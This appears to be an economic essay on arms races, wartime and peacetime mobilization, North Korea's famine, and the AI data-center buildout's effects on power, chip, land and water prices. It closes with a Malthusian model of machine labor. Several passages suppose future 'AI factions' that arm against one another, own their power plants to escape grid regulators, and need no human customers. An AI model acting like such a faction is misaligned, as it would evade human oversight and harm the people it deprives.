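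The British government had to pay for new warships while it was also introducing old-age pensions, and its 1909 budget covered both partly by raising taxes on the rich. The House of Lords rejected the budget, and it became law only after a general election. In Germany, conservatives in parliament blocked an inheritance tax the same year, which left the navy competing with the army for limited money. By 1912 the army was winning. German defense spending rose 40 percent in 1913, mainly to expand the army, and the government raised part of the money with a one-time levy on wealth. In 1914 Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers to Germany's 17.

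Voters and taxpayers therefore limited the naval race, and poor people in Britain gained a pension during it. But the wider rivalry continued. Germany slowed its naval buildup largely because it was expanding its army faster, and a year later the powers were at war and spending far more.

### A contest for everything the rivals produce

Economists who study conflict start from the fact that each rival has limited resources, which Richardson left out. A rival can use its resources to produce goods, or to make weapons and take what others produce. The standard contest model, in which rivals spend resources to win a share of a prize, describes this trade-off mathematically.

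Suppose *N* identical rivals each have *R* units of resources. Each spends *G* on arms and turns the rest into goods, which go into a common pool of size *B*. The rivals then divide the pool by fighting effort, and each receives the share

*p* = *G*ᵐ ÷ (the sum of *G*ᵐ over all rivals).

The exponent *m* measures the decisiveness of the contest. If *m* is 1, a rival with twice as many guns as its opponent gets 67 percent of the pool. If *m* is 0.1, it gets only 52 percent.

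One more unit of arms raises a rival's share by *mp*(1 − *p*)/*G*, which is worth *mp*(1 − *p*)*B*/*G* in goods. It also makes the pool one unit smaller, which costs the rival *p*. The rival stops adding arms when the gain equals the cost:

*m*(1 − *p*)*B*/*G* = 1

Since the rivals are identical, *p* is 1/*N* and *B* is *N*(*R* − *G*). Substituting these gives *m*(*N* − 1)(*R* − *G*) = *G*, so the share of resources that each rival spends on fighting is

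*G*/*R* = *m*(*N* − 1) / (1 + *m*(*N* − 1)).

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Two rivals | Five rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 29% |

In their survey of this research, *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) use the same pooled output and the same rule for dividing it. They find that two identical rivals each spend *m*/(*m* + 1) of their resources on arms, which matches the formula when *N* is 2.

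Adding factions reduces the amount of goods produced, whereas adding competitors to an ordinary market usually makes goods cheaper. With more rivals, each faction has more of other people's output to fight over and less reason to protect a pool when it will get only a small part of it. At a decisiveness of 1, going from two factions to five cuts what they produce by more than half.

These shares are close to those of the Second World War and far above those of any ordinary peacetime race. The main reason is probably the assumption that all of a rival's output can be seized. Germany before 1914 could not have seized half of Britain's output, and most of what Britons produced was never at stake in the naval race.

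Skaperdas's *Warlord Competition* models a contest over only part of the economy. Warlords take a fixed fraction of what producers make, plus rents from things like oil and diamonds, and fight one another for the total. With a decisiveness of 1, *L* warlords together spend (*L* − 1)/*L* of the contested amount on warriors, which is half for two warlords and four fifths for five. If a tenth of an economy's output is contested, two rivals together spend 5 percent of output on their militaries and five spend 8 percent, which looks much more like real peacetime budgets.

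The number of rivals matters less if each can reach only its neighbors. When Skaperdas arranges the warlords in a circle, where each can fight only those next to it, they spend half of the contested amount however many there are. AI factions with missiles and computer networks could probably attack one another at any distance, so the free-for-all version seems to fit them better.

The model's weak point is *m*. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of how weapons translate into victory, and without one, a researcher can choose a value that fits almost any budget. Spending of 5 percent between two rivals could mean that everything is at stake in a very indecisive contest, or that a tenth is at stake in a decisive one. The difference would matter for AI factions because new weapons that made victory more decisive would push spending up in the first case, while better ways of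 seizing factories and mines would do so in the second.

An arms race can use up resources even without a war. *Anarchy* (Skaperdas, 2005) models two countries that first choose their arms and then decide whether to fight or negotiate. War would destroy goods and its outcome is uncertain, so both usually do better by dividing the goods according to their chances of winning. But they still need the arms, because those determine what each side gets and no higher authority could enforce an agreement to disarm. Avoiding war saves the goods that fighting would have destroyed, but not the resources already used to make weapons.

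### An unarmed bystander

People who own resources but have no weapons would have a *G* of zero, so they would get none of the pool, however much they put into it.

Bystanders also make the rivals arm more heavily. Suppose two rivals and a bystander each have 100 units and *m* is 1. Without the bystander, each rival spends 50 on arms and ends up with 50 in goods. With the bystander's 100 in the pool, each rival spends 75 on arms, produces 25 and ends up with 75 in goods. The bystander produces four times as much as either rival and receives nothing. The rivals' extra arms spending equals half of what they took from the bystander. With five rivals, adding the bystander raises each rival's arms spending from 80 units to 96.

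No human population could live like this, since it would starve before producing the next 100 units. A ruler who needs that output has to leave producers something, as Skaperdas' warlords do. Producers in his account can also become warriors, so a warlord who wants more fighters has to offer at least what producers earn. Neither constraint would protect people whose labor a faction did not need on farms or in its army.

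The total loss depends partly on the formula. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* compares the version above, where success depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts, with one where it depends on the difference. Under the ratio version, someone with a single gun would take everything from a person with none, so neither peace without weapons nor submission by one side is possible. The difference version allows both. If every 10 units of enemy arms halve the weaker side's odds, an unarmed party facing 30 units still gets about 11 percent, though one facing 100 units gets only about 0.1 percent.

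The difference version seems more realistic for people living among AI factions, since a small population might keep something simply because seizing it takes effort. But this would protect them only while the factions' arsenals were modest, because a bystander's share shrinks as the factions arm, even if they arm only against each other.

### The United States and the Soviet Union

American military spending reached about 14 percent of output in 1953, at the end of the Korean War. It fell below 10 percent in the late 1950s, rose to about 9 percent in 1968 during the Vietnam War, then fell to about 5 percent by the late 1970s. The buildup under President Reagan brought it back to about 6 percent. The country could have spent much more. NSC-68, a 1950 policy paper for President Truman, pointed out that the United States could devote more than half of its output to defense and related purposes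 in an emergency, as it had in World War II.

Nobody knows what share of its output the Soviet Union spent on its military. The government published a defense budget of about 20 billion rubles a year, only 2 or 3 percent of output, which few outsiders believed. Until 1976 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated the true share at 6 to 8 percent. It then roughly doubled its estimate, to 11 to 13 percent, because its analysts concluded that Soviet arms factories were much less efficient than they had thought, so the same tanks and missiles cost the country about twice as much. By the mid-1980s the CIA's figure was 15 to 17 percent. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev raised the official budget to 77 billion rubles in 1989 and a year later spoke of 18 percent of national income. Some Soviet and Western economists put the share at a quarter or higher.

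The range is wide because Soviet planners set prices that did not reflect costs, and because economists disagreed about the size of the economy. If output was a third smaller than the CIA believed, an estimated burden of 15 percent rises to about 22 percent. A burden in the teens is most plausible for the last two decades, but it could have been higher.

Even so, the Soviet Union clearly spent a much larger share than the United States, and the contest model may explain why. Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that two equally productive rivals make the same quantity of arms even if one is richer, as long as the wealth gap is not too large. The economist Jack Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. The poorer side spends a larger share of its resources on arms because it has more to gain from taking than from producing. With resources of 120 and 60 and a decisiveness of 1, both spend 45, which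 is 38 percent for the richer rival and 75 percent for the poorer. The Soviet economy was around half the size of the American one, so the model predicts a Soviet share about twice as large. The actual ratio was at least that, although the model predicts the level of spending poorly.

This left Soviet civilians short of housing, cars, meat and decent clothes, but they did not starve. The last Soviet famine, in 1946–47, followed a drought and the destruction of the war, and by the 1970s the government was importing large amounts of grain, much of it to feed livestock. A military share in the teens kept living standards lower than they would otherwise have been, but still well above subsistence.

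*In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), by the political scientist Aaron Friedberg, is about why the United States did not mobilize more during the Cold War. Many Americans feared in the late 1940s that a long rivalry with the Soviet Union would create a "garrison state", a term that the political scientist Harold Lasswell popularized in 1941 for a state dominated by specialists in violence. Friedberg argues that hostility to strong government prevented this. Congress and business groups resisted higher taxes, compulsory military training for all young men and central control of industry. The government gave arms contracts to private companies instead of expanding its own factories, and it ended conscription in 1973. President Eisenhower relied heavily on nuclear weapons partly because they were cheaper than a large army. Friedberg thinks this restraint also made the country stronger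 in the long run, because it left the civilian economy free to grow.

His argument gives a political meaning to Richardson's *a*. It helps explain why the American share fell during the 1970s while Soviet forces were still growing, when a strong reaction term would have made it rise. But anti-statism cannot be the only reason. The United States was also rich, protected by two oceans and allied with most of the other industrial powers. Its European allies mostly spent a smaller share than it did, though several had much stronger traditions of central government. They could rely on American protection, so their restraint had little to do with distrust of the state.

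Nuclear weapons probably reduced the pressure too. Once a country can destroy its enemy's cities even after a surprise attack, another thousand warheads change little. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, finds that a system of armed rivals without a ruler can last only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. Nuclear deterrence provided the first condition, and both superpowers were rich enough to meet the second. South Asia offers a hint of the same effect. Smith reports that India's and Pakistan's military budgets followed an action-reaction pattern from 1962 to 1997, which seemed to break down at about the time both went nuclear. This is weak evidence, because it comes from one pair of countries and other things changed in those years.

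If AI factions could deter one another, their arms spending might level off even without voters. But deterrence might fail if a lead in computing allowed one faction to disable its rivals' weapons. Each improvement would then be worth more than the last, and factions would have strong reason to keep spending.

### North Korea

North Korea had more than a million people in its armed forces in the 1990s, out of a population of about 22 million. Estimates of its military spending mostly lie between 15 and 25 percent of output, but the country publishes no reliable accounts, so economists must first guess the size of its economy. South Korea, its main rival, was many times richer. According to the paradox of power, the poorer side should carry a heavy burden, but the gap was too large for the North to match the South's spending.

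North Korea's famine was at its worst from about 1995 to 1998. Demographic studies generally put the death toll between 240,000 and 1 million, though some estimates exceed 3 million.

Rations had been shrinking for several years before the floods of 1995 and 1996, which did serious damage and which the government blamed for the famine. North Korean farming depended on fertilizer and electric irrigation pumps, and both depended on fuel that the Soviet Union had supplied cheaply. Those supplies collapsed in the early 1990s. China, which had made up part of the loss, then cut its grain exports in 1994. Like Germany when Chilean saltpetre stopped arriving, North Korea had lost imports that its farms needed to grow enough food.

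Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland, in *Famine in North Korea* (2007), put more of the blame on the government. When foreign food aid began to arrive, the government cut its grain purchases abroad, so the aid partly replaced imports instead of adding to them. In 1999, when commercial grain imports had fallen below 200,000 tons, the government bought 40 MiG-21 fighter jets and eight military helicopters from Kazakhstan.

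That purchase is better evidence of crowding out than the overall military share. Most of the military budget consisted of soldiers' labor and domestically made weapons, which could not have paid for foreign grain. Fighter jets and grain imports both required foreign currency, which North Korea was short of. Maize and wheat mostly cost between $100 and $200 a ton in the 1990s, so a million tons would have cost $100 to $200 million before shipping. That would have provided 5 million people with about 550 grams a day for a year. It was a large but not impossible sum for a country that exported perhaps a billion dollars' worth of goods a year.

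A smaller army would also have left more fuel for tractors and more workers for the harvest, although soldiers did a good deal of farm and construction work. It would not have restored the supply of Soviet oil. The loss of Soviet support probably caused North Korea's food crisis, and the priority the regime gave to the military and its own survival helps explain why the crisis turned into mass starvation.

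Cuba lost the same patron at the same time as North Korea. Cubans went hungry and adults lost an average of about 5 kilograms, but there was no mass famine. The government cut its armed forces by more than half during the decade, let farmers sell food at market prices and opened the country to tourists. Cuba also had a warmer climate, emigrants who could send money home, and no heavily armed rival across a land border, so the size of the army can't explain the whole difference.

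The North Korean state gave food first to the capital, the security forces and senior officials. The industrial northeast suffered badly after the state largely stopped sending grain there in the mid-1990s. Many of its factories had closed for lack of fuel and parts, so their workers were less useful to the state. The government also cut the grain that farm families could keep from 167 kilograms per person a year to 107. Farmers responded by hiding grain and working on private plots, much as German farmers had done in 1917. People eventually fed themselves by trading in illegal markets, which the state tolerated because it could no longer feed them.

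Of the peacetime cases, North Korea comes closest to a faction with a very low *a*. Its citizens could not vote, strike or publish complaints, and leaving the country was a crime. Yet the government did not mobilize without limit. It accepted foreign aid and tolerated the markets, and its military share never came close to those of 1943. It still needed soldiers, farmers and some factory workers to stay alive.

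### Military spending today

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) put world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion, a total that covers most countries but excludes North Korea. Spending rose for the eleventh year in a row and set a record in real terms. It equalled 2.5 percent of world output, the highest share since 2009.

| | Share of output, 2016 | Share of output, 2025 | Real growth in spending, 2016–25 |
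|---|---|---|---|
| World | 2.2% | 2.5% | 41% |
| United States | 3.4% | 3.1% | 11% |
| China | 1.7% | 1.7% | 62% |
| Germany | 1.1% | 2.3% | 118% |
| Poland | 1.9% | 4.5% | 207% |
| Russia | 5.4% | 7.5% | 96% |
| Ukraine | 3.7% | 40% | 1,501% |

The Chinese, Russian and Ukrainian figures are estimates. China's is the most informative about peacetime races. China has increased its military spending for 31 years in a row, the longest run in SIPRI's records, yet it spends the same share of its output as in 2016. A fast-growing economy can support an arms race without taking a larger share of output from civilians. This counts against the resource argument, but only as long as the growth produces things civilians can use.

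Ukraine is the only country on the list with a share like those of the Second World War, and it is fighting for survival on its own territory. Foreign partners gave or lent it $52.2 billion for its state budget in 2025, equal to about three fifths of its military spending. Russia is fighting the same war by choice and has a larger economy, and its share is less than a fifth of Ukraine's. Algeria had the highest share after Ukraine, at 8.8 percent, largely because of its long rivalry with Morocco.

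So rivalry alone does not normally lead states to anything like total mobilization. But the cost that restrains governments is not fixed, and they are finding ways to lower it. NATO's members agreed in 2025 to raise their spending target from 2 percent of output to 5 percent by 2035, with at least 3.5 percent for core military spending. Germany has exempted military spending above 1 percent of output from its limit on government borrowing, so today's taxpayers feel less of the expense. Britain has paid for part of its increase by cutting foreign aid, whose recipients cannot vote in British elections.

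## The AI data-center buildout of 2024–2026

Five American technology companies planned to spend about $810 billion in 2026, mostly on data centers for artificial intelligence. That is about 2.6 percent of US output, not far below the 3.1 percent spent on the US military in 2025. The companies are competing with other people for electricity, memory chips, land and water, so the buildout is a small, measurable example of some buyers pricing out others. People run all five companies, though, and nobody has starved because of them.

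The reasoning behind the spending resembles that of an arms race. In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told investors that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. The American and Chinese governments encourage the buildout partly because each fears falling behind the other.

### The size of the buildout

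In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) added up the capital spending (buildings and equipment) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending (billions) | $155 | $226 | $381 | $755 | $1,090 |
| Share of US output | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

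The companies have since raised their plans for 2026. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, an Italian news report from November, puts them at about $220 billion for Amazon, $200 billion for Alphabet, $175 billion for Microsoft and $150 billion for Meta. Oracle's $65 billion brings the total to $810 billion. In the third quarter, the first four spent $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

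The 2.6 percent figure probably overstates how much of the American economy AI is using. The companies build all over the world and buy many of their chips from Taiwan and South Korea. They were also spending about $150 billion a year before the boom on things like warehouses, offices and ordinary cloud computing. Without that amount, the share falls to 2.1 percent. The full $810 billion is about 0.7 percent of world output.

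Data centers account for a larger share of electricity use than of economic output. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that they used 176 terawatt-hours in the United States in 2023, or 4.4 percent of the country's electricity. The International Energy Agency put their worldwide use at 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and expected it to more than double by 2030. Both estimates include ordinary data centers that store photos and run websites.

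### Electricity

The best evidence on who pays comes from PJM, which runs the power grid for Washington, D.C., and 13 states, mostly in the Mid-Atlantic and Midwest. PJM holds capacity auctions, in which power plant owners offer to have their plants available in a future year. PJM pays the same price for every plant it accepts, and the most expensive plant it needs sets that price.

A small increase in demand can therefore cost other customers a lot. Suppose they buy 100 units of capacity at $50 each, for $5,000. Data centers then need another 5 units, and the owner of the only plant that can supply them asks for $100 a unit. The price rises to $100 for everyone. The data centers pay $500, while the other customers pay $10,000 for the same 100 units. Most of the extra money is a scarcity rent that goes to the owners of plants that were already supplying capacity.

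PJM's independent market monitor estimates that data centers added $6.3 billion to the cost of the July 2026 capacity auction, according to *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026). The article adds that data centers accounted for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions. PJM buys capacity for the demand it expects, including demand from data centers that do not exist yet, so customers can pay more because of projects that are never finished.

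Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026) reports that including data centers in the capacity market added $11.11 per megawatt-hour to the cost of wholesale power in the first half of 2026, or 9.7 percent of the $114.50 total. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 more each month if its utility passed on the whole amount. This would be a minor expense for most families but a serious one for those already struggling to pay their bills.

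The total wholesale cost had risen by $38.34 since the first half of 2025, mostly because energy itself cost more as fuel prices and penalty charges for overloaded transmission lines rose. Judging by the $11.11 figure, data centers were not the main cause. But that figure covers only the capacity market, and data centers also use energy and transmission lines, so their full effect was probably larger.

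The monitor's method has another weakness. Leaving out the same amount of demand from air conditioners would lower the price by about as much, so one could blame air conditioners instead. Blaming data centers makes more sense because they account for much of the recent growth in demand, but the estimate measures how much their demand affects the price and doesn't prove that they alone caused the increase.

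Growth in demand can also make electricity cheaper. Much of a utility's cost is for poles, wires and power plants, which it has to pay for no matter how much power it sells. If those cost $1 billion a year and customers use 10 billion kilowatt-hours, the utility has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. If a data center adds 2.5 billion kilowatt-hours without needing new lines or plants, the charge falls to 8 cents. If it needs new ones that cost $500 million a year, the charge rises to 12 cents.

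Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, American states where electricity use grew quickly tended to have smaller increases in average retail prices than other states. This is a good reason to doubt that every new data center raises its neighbors' bills. But the study period ended before PJM's high capacity prices took effect in June 2025, and average prices include industrial customers, who usually pay less than households. Spare capacity seems to matter here much as it did for American mobilization in 1940, since new demand raises prices for everyone once that capacity is used up.

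### Memory chips

Consumers have felt the buildout most clearly in the price of phones and computers. Phones and laptops need a type of memory called DRAM, which chipmakers also use to make the faster, more expensive memory that AI data centers need. *AI is gobbling up the world's memory chips* (Yang and Chang, 2026) reports that the largest memory manufacturers turned to supplying the AI industry, and that prices for both kinds of memory nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 from the previous quarter. By August, DRAM and the flash memory that stores files cost device makers over 300 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Smartphone Market Insights* from the market research firm IDC.

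AI customers have reserved much of the memory supply in advance. IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the available capacity for both kinds of memory (reported in Gangwar 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). Phone makers without such agreements have to bid for the rest.

The table combines Gangwar's figures with those in Sözcü's *Telefon fiyatlarına zam kapıda*, a Turkish newspaper report on the same IDC forecast. The last row comes from subtraction.

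| | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price of a smartphone | $455 | $586 | $682 |
| Smartphones shipped (millions) | 1,267 | 1,090 | 953 |
| Priced below $200 (millions) | 533 | – | 180 |
| Priced at $200 or more (millions) | 734 | – | 773 |

The whole decline would be in phones that cost less than $200. Shipments of more expensive phones would rise slightly, although some of these will be models that used to cost less.

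The disappearance of cheap phones also raises the average price, so the average overstates the increase for someone buying an expensive phone. The average price of all phones rises by 50 percent between 2025 and 2027, but if phones below $200 cost $130 on average in both years, the average for phones at $200 or more rises by only about 17 percent. The 17 percent figure understates the increase for any particular model, because a phone that goes from $180 to $220 joins the more expensive group and pulls its average down.

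People in poorer countries lose the most. In June, IDC expected smartphone shipments in 2026 to fall by 23 percent in the Middle East and Africa but by only 6.3 percent in North America, according to FutureFive New Zealand's *IDC forecasts record smartphone shipment slump in 2026* (2026). In the second quarter, shipments of phones priced below $100 fell by almost 60 percent. In 1943, war workers in Bengal similarly outbid villagers for rice. Being priced out of new phones is much less severe, since someone who can't afford one can keep their old phone or buy a used one.

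Computers have become more expensive too. IDC expected the average price in the last quarter of 2026 to be 34.8 percent higher than a year earlier, and to rise by another 15.7 percent in 2027. It forecast that shipments would fall to 227 million in 2027, the fewest since 2005.

These are forecasts, and IDC has revised them often. Its estimate of the average phone price in 2026 rose from $523 in February to $586 in December. AI was not the only cause, because the war between the United States and Iran raised the cost of oil and transport. But phone shipments have already fallen, by a record 22 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026).

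Memory makers have promised to produce more in response to high prices, but new chip factories take years to build, and IDC expects AI and server customers to get the new capacity first. It does not expect relief for phone and computer buyers until the second half of 2028.

### Land and water

Farmland is the resource that matters most to this argument, and data centers have taken very little of it. Meta is building one of the largest on 2,250 acres of former farmland in Louisiana, with a planned capacity of at least 2 gigawatts. At that ratio, 100 gigawatts of data centers would need about 112,500 acres, or about 0.013 percent of the 880 million acres of farmland in the United States. The American Farmland Trust estimates that other development used up or broke up about 2,000 acres of farmland a day between 2001 and 2016, or about 112,000 acres every eight weeks.

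Supplying the electricity from solar power could take more than 20 times as much land as the data centers themselves. Running 100 gigawatts of data centers around the clock would require about 400 gigawatts of panels, because panels produce nothing at night and less under cloud. At 6 acres per megawatt, that is 2.4 million acres, or about 0.3 percent of American farmland. This is still a small share, and developers could put many of the panels in deserts.

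Data centers also use little of the country's water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, mainly for cooling. Irrigation on American farms consumes that much in about six hours. The power plants that supplied the data centers consumed another 211 billion gallons, equal to about three days of irrigation.

Local effects can be much larger. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centers used 355 million gallons of water in 2021, more than a quarter of what the city supplied. A company can build in a dry area because land and power are cheap there, and plentiful water in another state doesn't help the people who share its aquifer.

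Developers complain of a shortage of land. Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* lists undeveloped land for data centers among the things companies are competing for, along with power, fiber-optic cable and water for cooling chip factories. But developers want large sites near power lines, and such sites are much scarcer than farmland.

### What has limited the damage

US power developers planned to add a record 86 gigawatts of generating and storage capacity in 2026, according to the US Energy Information Administration. About half of it was solar, which produces nothing at night, so it will do less to meet data centers' constant demand than 86 gigawatts of plants that can run day and night.

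Regulators have also shifted some of the cost back to the companies. Since 2025, large new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio have had to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they say they will need, even if they use less. The utility's list of proposed projects then shrank from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Many of the projects that dropped off the list had probably been speculative.

PJM limited prices more directly, with a cap that it adopted under pressure from Pennsylvania's governor. The price in its December 2025 auction hit the cap, at about $333 per megawatt-day, and PJM calculated that it would have been about $530 without the cap. The cap held down customers' bills, but the auction still bought about 6.6 gigawatts less than PJM needed to meet its reliability target. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (Howland, 2026) reports that consumer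 advocates and the market monitor asked PJM in November 2026 to postpone its next auction until it removed data centers from the forecast. The monitor wants data centers to supply their own new generation instead.

Residents have stopped or slowed many projects. The research group Data Center Watch counted $64 billion in projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In August 2025, a Virginia judge voided the approval of a 2,100-acre complex because the county had not given the public proper notice. A developer delayed in one county may build in another instead, so the $64 billion does not measure how much the buildout shrank.

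The strongest intervention so far came from Texas, whose government usually welcomes industry. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered state agencies to stop connecting new data centers to the main Texas grid until an audit was complete. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that developers must disclose how much power and water each project would use, who owns it, what public money it receives and how it would affect its neighbors. ERCOT, which runs the grid, also paused its first study of how much power to allocate to each large project.

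By then, ERCOT had received requests for 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of it for data centers. Its record demand, set on July 22, was 91 gigawatts, according to *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026). Most of these projects will never be built, because developers often reserve a place in the queue before they have money or customers. But if only a fifth of the requested data-center capacity were built, it would still need almost as much power as ERCOT's record demand.

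The pause may not cover about 50 counties outside ERCOT's area, or data centers that generate all their power on site (The National Law Review, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections*, 2026). Abbott partly closed these gaps on September 21, when he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data-center projects. He also wants the next legislature to end financial incentives for data centers (FOX 26 Houston, *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*). Some policy experts doubted from the start that the audits would slow growth much (Cobler, *Data center audit lacks specifics*, 2026). A short pause would mainly remove weak projects, leaving the strong ones with less competition for power.

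Investors may limit the buildout more than any regulator does. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft lost a combined $900 billion in market value on one day in October 2026 after reporting their results. All but Microsoft had spent more cash that quarter than they took in. Bank of America estimates that the largest builders could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, which would leave them about $163 billion short. They can borrow or sell shares to cover that, but only as long as investors expect the data centers to pay off.

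### Beside a war economy

The buildout takes 2.6 percent of US output, about one sixteenth of the 42 percent that the American military took in 1944 and an even smaller fraction of the British and Soviet wartime shares. Its share has also risen more slowly, by about 1.8 percentage points since 2024, compared with 29 points for the American military between 1940 and 1942.

The buildout's share has roughly doubled every year since 2025, and at that rate it would reach the American wartime level in 2030. But Wachter and Wachter's estimate for 2027 implies growth of only 44 percent, and the companies are already having trouble paying for the buildout. Unlike Amazon, the US government in 1942 could tax, borrow from the public and order factories to stop making cars.

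The share of output is a poor guide to how scarce a race makes particular goods, though. A buildout worth under 3 percent of one country's output has helped tie up about half of the world's memory capacity while using very little farmland. The effect on people therefore depends on which inputs the racers need and how quickly suppliers can make more. If AI factions wanted mostly chips and electricity, food could stay plentiful for a long time, although farmers would pay more for irrigation and for fertilizer, which takes a lot of energy to make.

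The memory shortage supports the resource argument's claim that people can be harmed without anyone being hostile to them. Chipmakers sold to whoever paid most, and the people with the least money lost out. We can infer little from the shortage about what happens when the losses become serious, because voters, regulators and customers still have power over the companies involved. Abbott could pause the data centers because they needed a connection to a grid his state controlled, and because their owners obey the law. The same companies sell advertising, cloud services and subscriptions, and would lose much of their income if the public became too poor to buy anything.

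An AI faction that owned its power plants and traded mainly with other factions would need neither a grid connection nor human customers. Data centers with their own gas turbines can already avoid much of what a grid operator might demand, and rising electricity prices give owners a reason to install turbines.

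## Horses, land and machines: the Malthusian model of an AI economy

American farms had 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918 and fewer than 3 million in 1960. Farmers bought tractors, kept fewer horses, and used the land that had grown horse feed for other things, though they had nothing against the animals. Some economists think the number of human workers could fall in the same way if machines did their jobs for less than it costs to keep a person alive.

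### What happened to the horses

*Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that a mature farm horse ate the crops from about three acres a year. Between 1880 and 1920, draft animals on farms consumed the crops from about 22 percent of harvested US cropland, and those in cities and mines another 5 percent. Feed for horses and mules took up 93 million acres of cropland in 1915, 65 million in 1930 and 5 million in 1960.

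Using good land to feed horses made sense as long as nothing better could pull a plow. Suppose a farm has 100 acres and needs eight horses, which eat the crops from 24 of those acres. Without horses, the other 76 acres would produce very little, so growing feed on the 24 acres is worthwhile. Once a tractor can do the same work, the farmer can grow crops for sale on all 100 acres. Keeping the horses now costs the farmer whatever those 24 acres could earn, so a tractor that costs less than that is worth buying.

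Tractors saved money in other ways too. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, cites a study from the American South in which tractors cut the operating costs of certain jobs by up to 50 percent per acre. By 1944, they were also saving farmers about 760 million hours a year of animal care. The switch from animals still took decades, and in 1940 about four fifths of farms with a tractor also had horses or mules.

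Most of the freed land went to growing food and fiber for people and to grazing cattle. Olmstead and Rhode think the extra land almost certainly pushed down crop and livestock prices between the wars. Horses' feed was therefore probably cheaper than it would otherwise have been, but the horses still disappeared because their work had lost even more of its value. People competing with AI factions could be worse off than the horses, because their wages could fall while the price of their food rose.

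From 1948 to 1958, about 40 percent of the horses and mules that left American farms were slaughtered to feed animals, mostly dogs and cats. The U.S. horse population later partly recovered, to 5.3 million in 1999, because people liked horses and could afford to keep them. Almost all of these horses were for recreation. AI factions that were rich and fond of people might keep us too. The number of people would then depend on how many the factions wanted.

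### Land, labor and subsistence

The economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population growth tends to use up any gain in the food supply. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, describes the economy of that era with the equation

*Y* = *A* · *F*(*T*, *L*)

where *Y* is output, *A* is technology, *T* is land and *L* is labor. The amount of land is fixed, so each additional worker adds less output than the one before. The output that one more worker adds is called the marginal product of labor, and in a competitive market it equals the wage. When it is higher than the cost of keeping a person alive, the population grows, which brings it down. When it is lower, the population shrinks. The population therefore settles where the marginal product equals a person's upkeep.

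For example, let *A* be 2 and let *F* be the square root of *T* × *L*. With 100 units of land, output is 20√*L* and the wage is 10/√*L*. If a person needs 1 unit of output to live, the population stops growing at 100. If better technology doubles *A*, the wage rises to 2, but the population then grows to 400 and the wage falls back to 1.

The Industrial Revolution broke this pattern in richer countries. Output grew faster than population, partly because people chose to have fewer children. Labor became the scarce input, and Korinek estimates that the average return to labor rose to about 20 times what people need to survive.

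### Workers that can be copied

Machines that could do any human job would make labor plentiful again. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2018) models this by replacing *L* with *L* + *M*, where *M* is the number of machines, each as productive as a person. A person and a machine that do the same work then earn the same wage. Owners build more machines as long as each one earns more than it costs to run and eventually replace, so the machine population, like the human population, grows until a machine's marginal product equals its upkeep. But a machine's upkeep may be much lower than a person's.

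In the example, suppose a machine's upkeep is 0.25.

| | People | Machines | Output | Wage | Rent per unit of land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people | 25 | 0 | 100 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Malthusian limit | 100 | 0 | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| With copyable machines | 100 | 1,500 | 800 | 0.25 | 4 |

Machines have quadrupled both output and land rents, but a person who lives on wages now earns a quarter of what she needs. If further progress halved a machine's upkeep again, the wage would halve and the rent would double. The cost of computing has roughly halved every two years for decades, while the amount of food a person needs has stayed about the same.

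The example also assumes that food costs no more than before, which is too optimistic. Growing food takes land and energy, and machines would compete with farms for both. If rent makes up half the cost of food, a fourfold rise in rent makes food two and a half times as expensive. Korinek likewise suggests that housing, energy and food may become more expensive relative to computers, robots and human labor.

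Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, argues that a minute share of an astronomically large economy might buy only a minute amount of food. Most of the growth might be in things like online services, while food stayed scarce and its price kept climbing. This weakens a common reassurance about inequality, put forward by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that even a minute share of such an economy would be a fortune.

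Korinek and Stiglitz expect that people would do well at first. The early machines would make many goods cheaper and would mostly need materials such as silicon, which people hardly consume. People and machines would compete fiercely for land and energy only later. Even then, the human population could shrink without starvation, because people decided they could not afford enough children to replace themselves.

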